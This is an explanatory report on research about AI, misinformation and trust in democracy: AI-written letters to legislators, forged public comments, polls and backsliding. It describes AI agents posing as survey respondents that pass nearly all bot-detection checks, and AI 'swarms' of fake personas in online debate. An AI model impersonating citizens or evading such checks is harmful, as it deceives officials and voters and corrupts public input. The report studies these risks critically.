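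One warning about misinformation probably lowers satisfaction with democracy by 0 to 0.2 standard deviations. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the effects of repeated warnings to accumulate. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. Americans in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's comparison group already rated the problem of made-up news at 5.6 out of 7, so years of warnings may have had most of their effect before the experiment began.

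Not warning people about manipulation also has a downside, because a short warning can roughly halve a chatbot's influence on their political views. A warning that explains how a chatbot might mislead the reader may be safer than one about how easily it misleads everyone else, though researchers would need to compare the two directly.

### People who suspect AI in the campaign

The experiments above were about misinformation in general. There is less evidence about AI, and most of it comes from surveys. For *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Labarre and Christoffersen (2026) surveyed 1,003 Americans during the 2024 presidential election and 1,059 after it. In both surveys, people who reported more frequent exposure to suspected AI-made campaign material had less confidence in the election.

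The survey recorded how much AI material people suspected they had seen, not how much they actually saw, so this result doesn't establish that AI material lowers confidence. Most people are bad at recognising AI content, as the German newspaper's picture quiz showed. Suppose two voters scroll past the same 20 campaign posts, five of which are AI-made, and neither can tell which. The voter who thinks elections are crooked suspects ten of them, and the one who trusts elections suspects two. A survey would link seeing more AI material with lower confidence, even though both voters saw the same posts.

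Australian research gives some support to this reverse explanation. Biddle, Chernykh and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, False Information, and Electoral Integrity Perceptions*, surveyed Australians before and after the May 2025 election. People who thought government politicians were corrupt reported that false information about candidates and parties spread more often. So did people who voted for the losing Coalition, compared with those who voted for Labor, which won. Losing an election apparently makes people more likely to think lies shaped the campaign, or at least to say so.

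Expectations may also affect how much false information people think is spreading. Before the election, 44% of Australians thought generative AI would make elections less fair, and 11% thought it would make them fairer. After it, 52% of those who had expected harm said false information had spread often or very often, compared with 43% of the rest. The first group may have seen more false information, but they may also have been looking for it.

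After the election, 68% of people who had expected AI to make elections less fair were satisfied with democracy, compared with 78% of those who had not. Most of this difference probably has other causes. Once the researchers accounted for age, education, where people lived and how much false information they thought had spread, the remaining link between worry about AI and satisfaction was weak enough that it might be due to chance.

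Satisfaction with democracy among all Australians rose from 67% before the election to 73% after it. An ordinary election can evidently raise people's opinion of their democracy even when worry about AI is widespread. Both main party leaders behaved well on election night, with the loser conceding and the winner calling campaign disagreements essential to democracy.

Australians also seemed to separate their complaints about the campaign from their view of the count. Those who thought false information was common were much more likely to suspect that candidates misused voters' data or that foreign groups influenced the election, but they were no less likely to think that officials were fair or had counted the votes fairly. That fits the idea that presumed influence damages a different kind of trust than fraud claims do. A pollster who asks only about the count could miss this damage.

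Australian National University's *Artificial Intelligence, False Information, Trust in Elections and Satisfaction with Democracy*, which summarises a talk from May 2026, makes the stronger claim that reported exposure to false information "reduces" satisfaction with democracy. The team's survey can't show this, for the same reasons the American surveys can't.

### An Australian experiment on AI and elections

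The same university ran an experiment in December 2025 that could help to settle which way the cause runs. Biddle, Chernykh and Sanhueza Petrarca (2025), in *AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy*, describe a plan to ask about 3,500 Australian adults to imagine an election in an unnamed country and an investigation into the use of AI there. Three details of the story varied at random:

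- The investigator was the electoral commission, an independent fact-checking organisation or a social media platform.
- AI-generated false information dominated online election content, made up a moderate amount of it or hardly appeared.
- Almost no voters, some voters or most voters could identify AI-generated political content.

Participants then answered questions about their satisfaction with democracy, their trust in the outcome and the election's legitimacy. The third detail comes closest to testing presumed influence, because it changes how easily AI could have fooled other voters. If the amount of false information is held constant and trust is still lower when almost nobody could spot the AI content, that would be good evidence for the theory.

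The team finished collecting data in December 2025 for the most direct test of whether beliefs about AI and other voters lower trust, but the experiment's public registration lists no results.

In the planned experiment, each version of a detail goes to about 1,170 people, so comparing two versions gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.12 SD, similar to the effects in the American experiments. But according to Biddle and colleagues' analysis plan, the team will treat a change as meaningful only if it reaches 0.3 points on a four-point scale. That is nearly 0.4 SD, judging by how Australians answered the satisfaction question in May 2025, so an effect as large as the American ones would fall well short of the threshold.

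Participants may also react less to an imaginary country than they would to their own. Every version of the story mentions AI-generated false information, so the experiment has no comparison group that heard nothing about it.

### Resentment of AI as a messenger

People may also lose trust because they think it is wrong for a machine to do a campaigner's job, whatever its effect on other voters. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) tested this in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* on 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons in February and March 2026. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read a short description of a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk about it. The description said whether a human or an AI chatbot would do the talking, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

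| Change on a seven-point scale (US / UK) | Persuading instead of informing | AI instead of a human |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the contact acceptable | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Feeling it threatens their freedom to decide | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Negative views of the organisation behind it | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| Wanting to avoid campaigns in future | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |

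Using AI hurt the organisation's reputation by about 0.4 standard deviations in both countries, several times the effect that an alarmist article had on satisfaction with democracy. People seem to object to persuasion mainly because they feel that someone is trying to control their opinions, and to AI mainly because they consider it an improper way to run a campaign.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected people to object to persuasive AI more strongly than their separate objections to AI and to persuasion would predict, because a machine that tries to change minds might seem especially manipulative. They found no sign of this in either country. In Britain, several of the combined effects were smaller than the sum of the separate ones, perhaps because people who already dislike a campaign have less room to dislike it more.

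The researchers measured trust in the organisation doing the persuading, so these results don't show a loss of trust in democracy. A voter might reasonably trust a campaign less for sending a chatbot while trusting parliament as much as before. Trust could fall more widely if every party used chatbots and people concluded that politicians as a group no longer bothered to talk to them. However, trust in political parties is already so low that it can't fall much further.

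Participants were also only imagining a chatbot, and their annoyance may fade if they use one and find it useful. People who tried AI in the persuasion contest enjoyed it more than talking to canvassers. In the outreach experiment, people disapproved of AI, but its use didn't measurably change their willingness to take part. So disapproval may not protect voters from persuasion, and campaigns that care only about winning could decide to accept the damage to their reputation.

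The participants knew that the campaign was using AI, as voters will where the law requires campaigns to disclose it. A campaign that hides its chatbot avoids this resentment until somebody exposes it, and the reaction could then be worse. Disclosure rules let people protect themselves, but they also remind voters how much machines now do in politics.

### When the institutions themselves use AI

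In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon joins other sceptics in doubting that AI propaganda will swing elections soon. He worries more about governments, politicians, platforms and news organisations using AI carelessly in their everyday work. People in many countries already dislike these institutions using AI and expect it to make them worse. If people come to believe that AI has made public services and news worse, or that politicians use it to interfere with elections, trust could fall even where they are mistaken.

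Three points support the argument. Propagandists have to find an audience, but everyone deals with the tax office. A government department's chatbot answers with the department's authority, so someone who gets a wrong deadline from it has good reason to blame the department. Finally, because AI is cheap, an institution short of money may adopt it before it works well.

But Simon's article is an opinion piece, and it gives no measurements of trust before and after an institution adopted AI. The outreach experiment only partly supports his argument, because people might object to a party's chatbot arguing about immigration but welcome one that renews their driving licence. AI could raise trust in the civil service if it shortened queues. If the service got worse, lower trust would be justified, and the remedy would be to fix the service rather than reassure the public.

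Careless use of AI by public bodies should first reduce trust in the civil service and other institutions that carry out policy, especially in the places that adopted AI earliest, whereas propaganda about politicians should mainly reduce trust in parliaments and parties. Researchers could compare neighbouring local authorities that introduced the same chatbot at different times, which would be much easier than tracing the effect of a covert campaign.

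### Romania's annulled election

Romania annulled its 2024 presidential election after deciding that online manipulation had spoiled the vote. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court confirmed that result after a recount, but days later, on 6 December, it annulled the whole election. The run-off was two days away, and voting abroad had already begun.

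Between the two decisions, the president declassified intelligence about Georgescu's campaign. The documents described thousands of TikTok accounts that became highly active in the two weeks before the vote, and payments to influencers whose posts helped him. Georgescu had officially declared that he had spent nothing. The court ruled that undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technology and AI had manipulated voters and given him an unfair advantage.

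The documents were fairly good evidence of coordinated promotion and of money that did not appear in the campaign's accounts, but much weaker evidence about votes. They did not show how many people changed their minds because of TikTok, or that Georgescu would have missed the run-off without it. Many Romanians were angry with the main parties and had their own reasons to choose an outsider. The documents also did not establish what AI contributed, as distinct from paid influencers and ordinary fake accounts.

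The documents also did not prove that Russia had run the TikTok campaign, though they pointed to a state actor and described Russian hostility to Romania. The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop then reported that the National Liberal Party, a mainstream party, had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up promoting Georgescu.

The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, responded in January 2025 with a report on when courts may annul elections. It warned against doing so based on classified intelligence alone, because voters can't check it. That standard is sensible for claims of presumed influence generally. A court that annuls an election because of manipulation asks people to accept that their fellow citizens' votes were not really their own, so it needs to show them the evidence.

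The annulment gave both sides a reason to lose trust. The highest court had told Georgescu's opponents that manipulation had nearly decided the presidency. His supporters had seen judges cancel a vote he was winning, and in March 2025 the authorities barred him from the rerun. Because these events came within four months of one another, comparing average trust before and after that winter can't show whether a fall came from the TikTok campaign, the official response or both. A survey would have to follow the same people through each event and ask whether they doubted the voters, the judges or the people who counted the ballots.

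Romanians did not give up on voting in the rerun. Turnout was about 53% in the first round in May 2025, almost the same as in November, and nearly 65% in the run-off. Turnout is a poor measure of trust, though, since angry people vote too. George Simion, a nationalist who had backed Georgescu, won the first round with about 41% but lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. Simion then asked the Constitutional Court to annul that result as well, alleging foreign interference and citing the court's earlier decision as a precedent, but the judges refused.

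## Fake citizens in consultations, letters and polls

Between elections, governments learn what people want from comments on proposed rules, letters and petitions, opinion polls, and public debate, much of it online. AI can now imitate a citizen in all of these at very little cost. Someone who sends fake comments to a regulator doesn't have to find a willing audience, as a propagandist targeting voters does, because staff have to deal with whatever arrives.

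### Why effort mattered

Writing a letter or comment took some effort, which showed that the writer cared. That made letters and comments useful even though they were never an accurate count of public opinion. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, by Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, explains that politicians have long treated mail as a sign that constituents care about an issue, especially when many raise the same point. Petitioners had to find people willing to sign, and pollsters could assume that sensible answers came from a person. Anyone who wanted to fake a crowd online had to pay people to pose as its members.

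Suppose a legislator's office gets 100 letters a week, all from constituents, and can answer only that many. A campaign then sends 900 AI-written letters that staff can't tell from the rest. Now only about ten of the 100 replies go to real people, and the 90 or so constituents who hear nothing conclude that nobody listens. Once the legislator learns that nine in ten letters are fake, he can no longer use the mail to judge public opinion, and he starts to doubt that the people writing in exist. Both sides lose trust, although nobody has come to believe a false claim about the government.

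Trust could also fall if fake letters fool a legislator's office. The legislator would then act against the wishes of most constituents, who might blame corruption for the decision.

### The fake comments of 2017

In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on repealing net neutrality, a set of rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

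Both sides of the net neutrality debate benefited from fake comments. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* attributes about 8.5 million to a campaign by broadband companies, which wanted repeal, and about 7.7 million to a single college student, who opposed it. Investigators also found half a million fake letters to Congress, according to CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021). The broadband companies had paid more than $4 million to lead generators, firms that collect people's details for marketers. The Attorney General found no evidence that the companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021).

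That works out at about 50 cents a comment, and the student's automated script presumably cost far less. It was therefore already cheap to submit fake comments in large numbers, but not to make them all different. Kreps and Kriner point out that only 6% of the comments were unique and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total, which made the manipulation easy to detect. A language model could have written a different comment for every invented citizen.

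Detecting the fake comments did not stop the FCC from repealing the rules that December. The fakes may not have changed the outcome either, since the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, already favoured repeal. As Marcum and Paine (2026) explain in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, American law requires agencies to consider what comments say, but not how many they receive. In 2018, Pai said the FCC would rebuild its comment system to guard against abuse.

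Regulations.gov, where Americans comment on federal rules, had another weakness until September 2026. Anyone who attached a file could say it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe how they used this to raise one total from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on new rules for federal grants, when the real figure was about 164,000. The government fixed this by deleting the question from the form.

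### AI-written letters to legislators

In 2020, Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators' offices would answer letters written by AI. Students wrote left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on these to produce more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. Overall, offices replied to the AI letters only 2 percentage points less often than to the students' letters. The gap was virtually zero on gun control and health, and about 4 points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

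A campaign that sent 1,000 AI-written letters would therefore expect about 20 fewer replies than if people had written them. If a person takes 15 minutes to write a letter, the campaign would save 250 hours.

The result is weaker evidence that legislators believed the letters, because an office that acknowledges most of its mail would reply to both kinds at similar rates even if staff had spotted the fakes. The students were not writing as real constituents either, so the experiment compared two kinds of fake letter. A reply also doesn't show that a letter changed a legislator's vote.

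Some of the AI letters were recognizably fake. In one, "Rebecca Johnson" described herself as a single father, a mistake current models would rarely make. Legislators from small districts said they could sometimes spot a fake from the name alone, but a campaign could avoid this by using the names of real residents.

### Forged emails in California

Someone seems to have used real residents' names in emails to a California regulator. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against a plan to put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan, while most items on its agenda get a handful of comments. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick,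 a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns.

The agency contacted about 175 of the supposed senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Only five replied, and three of them said they had not sent anything. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of forged emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and the people who replied may not be typical.

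AI's contribution is also unclear. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people, so many of the emails may have come from residents who agreed to let software write for them. Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board, but a federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge in court any penalties on gas appliances, and many people at the meeting objected to the cost. The plan would have passed if two members had changed sides.

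Some residents around San Francisco also said they had never written letters sent in their names, after a group organised by the Bay Area Council used a platform called Speak4 to email another air regulator. CleanTechnica (2026) reported in March that state lawmakers had asked California's attorney general to investigate the Los Angeles emails.

A British service called Objector raises a different problem. It scans planning applications for grounds to object and writes letters for people who really do oppose a development near their home. A council that used to get ten objections might now get 200, and could no longer tell how strongly the neighbours feel.

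California responded with a law, SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. Nobody voted against it in either chamber's final vote, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). Under it, AI systems no longer count as members of the public in the state's main laws on open meetings, public records and rule-making. The law also bans people from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). Residents may still use AI to write their own comments, as long as they don't send more than a person ordinarily would.

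Agencies may struggle to enforce this. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), the detection tools that California requires AI companies to provide check images, video and audio. They are therefore little help to an agency checking an email. Two civil liberties groups opposed an earlier version of the bill because they thought it would make participation harder without doing much about fraud.

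### AI that answers opinion polls

Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators who can't trust their mail could rely more on polls, but AI can answer those too. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that took online surveys as an invented person with an age, income, home state and political party. It kept track of its earlier answers, made plausible typing mistakes, and usually declined tasks that few humans could do, such as reciting the Constitution. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the standard questions for catching bots and careless people.

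A small number of fake respondents could change which candidate appears to lead a close race. If a poll of 1,600 people puts one candidate ahead by 48% to 47%, the lead is 16 people, and adding 17 fake supporters of the other candidate would reverse it. Westwood calculated that, in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed who was leading, and adding between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

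Getting fake respondents into the poll is harder. Many online pollsters choose respondents from a panel of people who signed up. If a panel has 100,000 members and the pollster picks 1,600, a saboteur would need more than 1,000 fake accounts to expect 17 of them to be chosen. Polls that pick phone numbers or addresses at random are probably immune, as Westwood acknowledges.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object in *Reply to Westwood* (2026) that passing one survey is much easier than maintaining a fake account on a platform that tracks its members' devices and past behaviour. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, and two of them have ties to Prolific. Their objection still seems right, because Westwood did not test his program inside a real panel.

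Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI answering surveys on seven platforms, using a set of tests that only 2.4% of people failed when surveyed in person. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that recruits through Amazon's MTurk. Some who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers. Most of the AI was probably used to earn money rather than to influence politics.

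An expert who knew the tests in advance built an AI agent that none of them caught, although the agent didn't attempt one of them. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues find this cost reassuring. It should deter people who take surveys for the money, but not necessarily a saboteur, who doesn't need to make a profit. At that price, 17 fake responses would cost about $106, plus the cost of setting up and maintaining the accounts.

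A manipulated poll that showed the losing candidate ahead could damage trust on election night, when that candidate's supporters might suspect fraud. Someone could also use fake respondents to make trust in democracy appear to be collapsing.

### Artificial crowds

AI could also fake a public debate. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) describes "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that pursue a shared goal, each with its own identity, memory and way of writing. The accounts adapt to how people respond and need little human supervision. Older bots were easier to catch because they tended to post the same things at the same times.

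In a local forum, 30 residents might be arguing about a housing development, with 20 against it and 10 in favour. If 15 AI accounts that have spent months there chatting about schools and football then speak up for the development, supporters appear to outnumber opponents by 25 to 20. A reader would see 25 separate opinions in favour, although 15 of them came from one source. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people are more influenced by what their peers seem to think than by evidence, and that a crowd's judgement is only reliable when its members think independently.

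The political scientist Henry Farrell and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in 2018 that democracies can cope with fierce disagreement about policy, but need citizens to share some basic knowledge about how the system works, including that elections are fair. An attack on that shared knowledge can do harm without persuading anyone to support a party or policy.

A swarm might do damage even after it is exposed. The *Science* paper predicts that people who learn that much of a debate is artificial will trust one another less, retreat into private groups and accuse real people of being bots.

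In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence campaigns at scale. They expected teams of humans and AI to come first. They also note that, by one estimate, only 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025. Most people there would not see a swarm's posts themselves, but journalists and officials who judge public opinion from social media could mistake those posts for the views of the whole country.

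Fake accounts in past campaigns mostly failed to get a response, which is some reason to doubt that AI accounts would influence people. But most of those accounts were unknown to the people they addressed. Nobody seems to have tested what an AI account could do after a year of friendly, regular posting in a small forum.

### Votes that citizens start themselves

In some countries, citizens can force a public vote on a law by collecting enough signatures. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) argues that such votes can relieve public anger, but only when people have time to debate the question and organisations strong enough to challenge the proposal. Citizens used to need lawyers to draft a law and a large organisation to collect signatures and win the campaign. Altman expects AI to make all of this much easier, which would lead to more votes with less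 debate before each one. The losers might then reject a result because they believe AI manipulated the winners' voters, a case of presumed influence.

Altman is probably right about drafting. Signatures are a bigger obstacle than the article suggests, because invented people can't provide valid ones where officials check them against the electoral roll. The claim that AI-tailored messages are vastly more effective than broadcast ones also conflicts with the British experiments, in which tailoring added very little. But ballot questions may be easier to influence than elections between famous candidates, as the chatbot experiment in Massachusetts suggests.

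Altman's main example is an imaginary European country in 2029, so the article describes a risk without measuring it. Among other remedies, it proposes a compulsory period of public debate between a proposal qualifying for the ballot and the vote. That seems worthwhile even if the forecast is wrong, since it would also give journalists time to expose a fake campaign.

### Whether fake citizens have lowered trust

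AI can imitate citizens well enough to get replies from legislators and pass many survey checks. But none of these studies measured whether such imitation lowers public trust in government, for example among constituents whose letters went unanswered or Californians who learned about the forged emails.

Researchers could test part of this fairly easily by surveying people who had commented on a regulator's proposal. They could truthfully tell a random half that the proposal had also received thousands of fake comments, then ask everyone whether they trusted the regulator and would comment again. Most citizens never comment on a regulation, so an effect on national trust would probably have to come from news coverage or from bad decisions based on fake input.

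AI may also help offices cope with the extra mail. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* summarises experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch in which AI raised constituents' trust by making replies more personal and responsive. If AI let the office in the earlier example answer 1,000 letters a week, all 100 real constituents would get a reply, but the legislator still wouldn't know what the public thought.

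### What identity checks would cost

The South Coast regulator is considering making commenters prove they are human. Suppose it would otherwise receive 1,000 real comments and 9,000 fake ones, and the check stops 99% of the fakes but deters 20% of the real people. It would be left with 800 real comments and 90 fake ones, so the share of real comments would rise from 10% to about 90%.

But the check might deter some groups more than others. If the real comments would have come from 500 homeowners against a plan and 500 tenants for it, a check that deterred 10% of the homeowners and 30% of the tenants would turn an even split into 450 to 350 against. The regulator would have removed nearly all the fraud but would still have a misleading picture of what people wanted.

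Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online have no identification and that whistleblowers and dissidents may need to stay anonymous. Identity checks could also discourage the carers, shift workers and disabled people whom online comments were meant to help. A lighter check, such as asking for a postcode, would exclude fewer people, but a campaign with a list of residents could easily pass it. One compromise is to verify people privately and let them comment anonymously, though commenters would have to trust whoever holds their details. Even a perfect check wouldn't stop a real person from letting a campaign write in their name.

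Agencies can avoid part of the problem by not treating comments as votes. They could read comments for new facts and arguments, and poll randomly chosen addresses when they need to know how many people agree. A thousand versions of the same argument would then count no more than one, although someone would still have to sort through them.

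## Whether distrust leads to democratic backsliding

Democratic backsliding usually begins when elected leaders weaken courts, the press, elections or other checks on their power. Distrust could help them by making people less willing to defend a parliament, but the evidence that it does is weak. There is better evidence that voters tolerate attacks on democracy out of loyalty to their own party or fear of the other one.

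### How elected leaders weaken democracy

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued that military coups and blatant election-day fraud had become less common since the Cold War. Elected leaders were instead removing checks on their power one at a time, often with parliament's approval. She called this executive aggrandizement. A government might force older judges to retire, replace them with loyalists, and put an ally in charge of licensing broadcasters. Each step can look like ordinary politics, so citizens may never see a clear moment to resist.

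*How Democracies Die* (2018), by Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, stresses two unwritten rules that slow democratic backsliding. Politicians should accept their rivals as legitimate, and they should hold back from using every legal power they have. A president who calls the opposition traitors has an excuse for breaking both rules. The book puts much of the responsibility on party leaders, who can refuse to nominate or ally with such a politician.

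*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how widespread backsliding has become. Its data come from V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that draws on more than 4,200 experts to measure countries' elections, courts, media and other institutions. At the end of 2025, the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies.

| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries becoming less democratic | 12 | 44 |
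| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 | 18 |
| Share of people in countries becoming less democratic | 9% | 41% |
| Share of people living in autocracies | 50% | 74% |

India accounts for about 18 of the 24 points in the last row, because it has almost 1.5 billion people and V-Dem now classes it as an autocracy.

Of the 44 countries becoming less democratic, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those (54%) are now autocracies. A declining democracy's actual chance of collapse may differ, because the count leaves out countries that have begun to recover, such as Poland and Brazil, and some where the decline ended in a stable autocracy, such as Turkey.

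Backsliding usually happens through executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power, though some of the 44 countries, including Niger and Myanmar, had military coups. Governments increased media censorship in 32 of the 44 countries, and the bodies that run elections lost independence in 25.

The United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025 on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, which runs from 0 to 1. V-Dem's experts reassess elections only in years when one is held, so the election part of the 2025 score still reflects the 2024 vote. The steepest fall was in Congress's checks on the president, which dropped from 0.86 to 0.61 in a single year. A few hundred legislators decide how closely to oversee a president, so falling public trust isn't an obvious explanation for that drop.

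Many of these ratings rely on judgement. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, show much less global decline, and that experts may have become gloomier. That criticism is weaker for countries where documented events support the ratings, such as the replacement of El Salvador's top judges.

Larry Bartels argues in *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023) that public opinion has contributed little to backsliding in Europe. Using surveys from the early 2000s onward, he found no general surge in distrust or in hostility to democracy. In Hungary and Poland, he argues, voters chose what looked like fairly conventional conservative parties, whose leaders then used their power to entrench themselves.

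Valgarðsson's data, which cover a longer period, show trust in parliament falling in parts of Europe, so whether opinion was stable depends partly on the period and the question asked. Bartels's account of Hungary is still persuasive. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote in 2010, after a severe recession and a leaked recording in which the Socialist prime minister admitted lying to the public. Distrust of that government helped Orbán win, but voters who wanted to remove it did not necessarily want to weaken the courts.

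### Whether public support protects democracy

If attitudes matter, democracies with more public support should last longer. Claassen (2020) tested this in *Does Public Support Help Democracy Survive?*, using up to 29 years of data for each of 135 countries. He collected results from 1,390 polls and used a statistical model to adjust for differences in wording and fill the gaps between surveys, as he explained on the political science site Good Authority.

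In Claassen's study, higher public support for democracy was followed by better democratic performance, even after adjusting for how democratic a country already was. Democracy Digest's *Understanding the roots of democratic backsliding* quotes him as saying that the benefit is limited to countries that are already democratic and comes from principled support. His study measured whether people want democracy, not whether they trust the institutions they have, so it doesn't directly test whether distrust leads to backsliding.

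The result did not hold in an analysis that accounted for uncertainty in the data. Claassen had used a single best estimate of support for each country and year. Those estimates might show support falling from 62% one year to 58% the next when it had really stayed at 60%. If democracy then declined, the random error would look like a warning sign.

Tai, Hu and Solt repeated the analysis in *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, this time accounting for measurement uncertainty, and found no support for the original conclusion, even after adding more surveys. Public support may still protect democracy, but these data can't show it. The case that trust protects democracy is weaker still, because it also depends on a link between trusting institutions and wanting democracy. In the German panel study, opposition to dictatorship barely changed after satisfaction with democracy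 did.

### Why voters tolerate attacks on democracy

Distrust could help an aspiring autocrat most directly when they attack an unpopular institution. In July 2021, Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, suspended a parliament that many Tunisians blamed for years of economic and political failure. Crowds celebrated in the streets, and he went on to dismantle much of the country's young democracy. Tunisians probably wouldn't have reacted this way if they had trusted their parliament, but a single case can't show how often distrust helps autocrats like this.

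Surveys often find that people who distrust politicians are more likely to vote for populist parties. But those parties also tell their supporters that politicians are crooks, so the distrust may come after the support.

Experiments give better evidence about what voters will overlook in a candidate. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked a national sample of Americans to choose between two invented candidates at a time. The candidates' parties, policies and backgrounds varied at random, and some took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring court rulings by judges from the other party.

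Candidates who took such a position lost about 11.7% of the vote on average. The loss fell to about 3.5% in match-ups that resembled real elections, where the candidates came from different parties and had typical policies for their party. Only about 13% of participants would switch to the other party's candidate because their own party's candidate had taken such a position. A 3.5% loss can decide a close race but wouldn't unseat a politician in a safe seat.

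Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, the 2017 special election for Congress in Montana. The day before the election, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, so the researchers could compare those votes with votes cast after the news broke. Gianforte lost support in politically moderate areas, but voters in strongly Republican areas largely stood by him, and he won.

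Neither test measured trust in institutions. A voter who forgives an undemocratic candidate may simply trust that candidate too much. Graham also argues that polarization has made voters less willing to put democracy first, according to the Niskanen Center's *Why Do Americans Accept Democratic Backsliding*. Voters who think the other party would ruin the country have more to lose by voting against their own party's rule-breaking candidate than voters who see little difference between the parties.

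Some people support breaking democratic rules because they expect their opponents to do it first. In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding* (2023), Alia Braley and colleagues surveyed 1,973 Americans and found that people were more willing to subvert democratic norms if they thought the other party's supporters were willing to. In *Position* (2026), Enríquez, Pei and Pentland call this a "subversion dilemma", because even people who value democracy may see no point in following the rules if the other side doesn't.

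Braley's team then ran experiments with 2,543 and 1,848 people, and told some of them that their political opponents were more committed to democratic norms than they had believed. Those participants became more committed to the norms themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them. This is the strongest evidence that a kind of distrust contributes to backsliding, because the researchers changed people's beliefs and saw their attitudes change. But it concerns distrust of other citizens, which survey questions about trust in parliament or the courts don't measure. The experiments also measured only what people said they would do. And politicians who keep accusing their rivals of cheating could quickly undo a correction.

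Distrust can also make people refuse to accept defeat. Leaders' fraud claims reduce their supporters' confidence in elections, but they didn't measurably increase support for political violence in the American experiments with Trump's tweets. The losing leader's response may matter more than voters' existing distrust of the count. Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol in 2021 after he refused to concede. When Orbán lost power in April 2026 after 16 years, he called the result "painful" and congratulated the winner, according to Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026).

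Finally, people who think politics is hopeless may stop voting, which makes it easier for a government to stay in power with the support of a loyal minority. Only about 11% of Tunisians voted in the parliamentary election of December 2022, which most parties boycotted. By contrast, PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) reports a record turnout of 79.5% in Hungary, which V-Dem had classed as an autocracy since 2018. People who are angry at a government can stay home or vote, and much probably depends on whether they see an alternative that could win.

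### When backsliding lowers trust

Leaders who attack institutions give people reasons to distrust those institutions. Supporters may believe the leader's accusations, while opponents lose faith in an institution that the leader has captured. This pattern fits the United States, where Democrats' confidence in vote counts fell after Trump tried to change the voting rules.

If democracies that lose trust backslide more often, distrust may be the cause, but other explanations would produce the same numbers. In a hypothetical group of 20 democracies, trust falls in ten, and six of those backslide. Trust holds steady in the other ten, and two of those backslide. Distrust could have helped reckless leaders win, those leaders could have caused the distrust, or a recession could have both lowered trust and brought them to power.

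If trust falls before a leader takes office, that suggests distrust contributed to any backsliding that follows, but the leader may have caused the fall. Many leaders spend years attacking institutions before they win. Trump, for example, called the 2016 election rigged before the vote. Researchers would need to measure trust before the attacks began and follow the same people afterwards.

Low trust isn't enough by itself to cause backsliding. Trust in parliament fell in Australia, France and Spain in the decades before 2019, but none of them is among the 44 countries that V-Dem lists as becoming less democratic. It also fell in Argentina, Italy and the United States, which are on the list.

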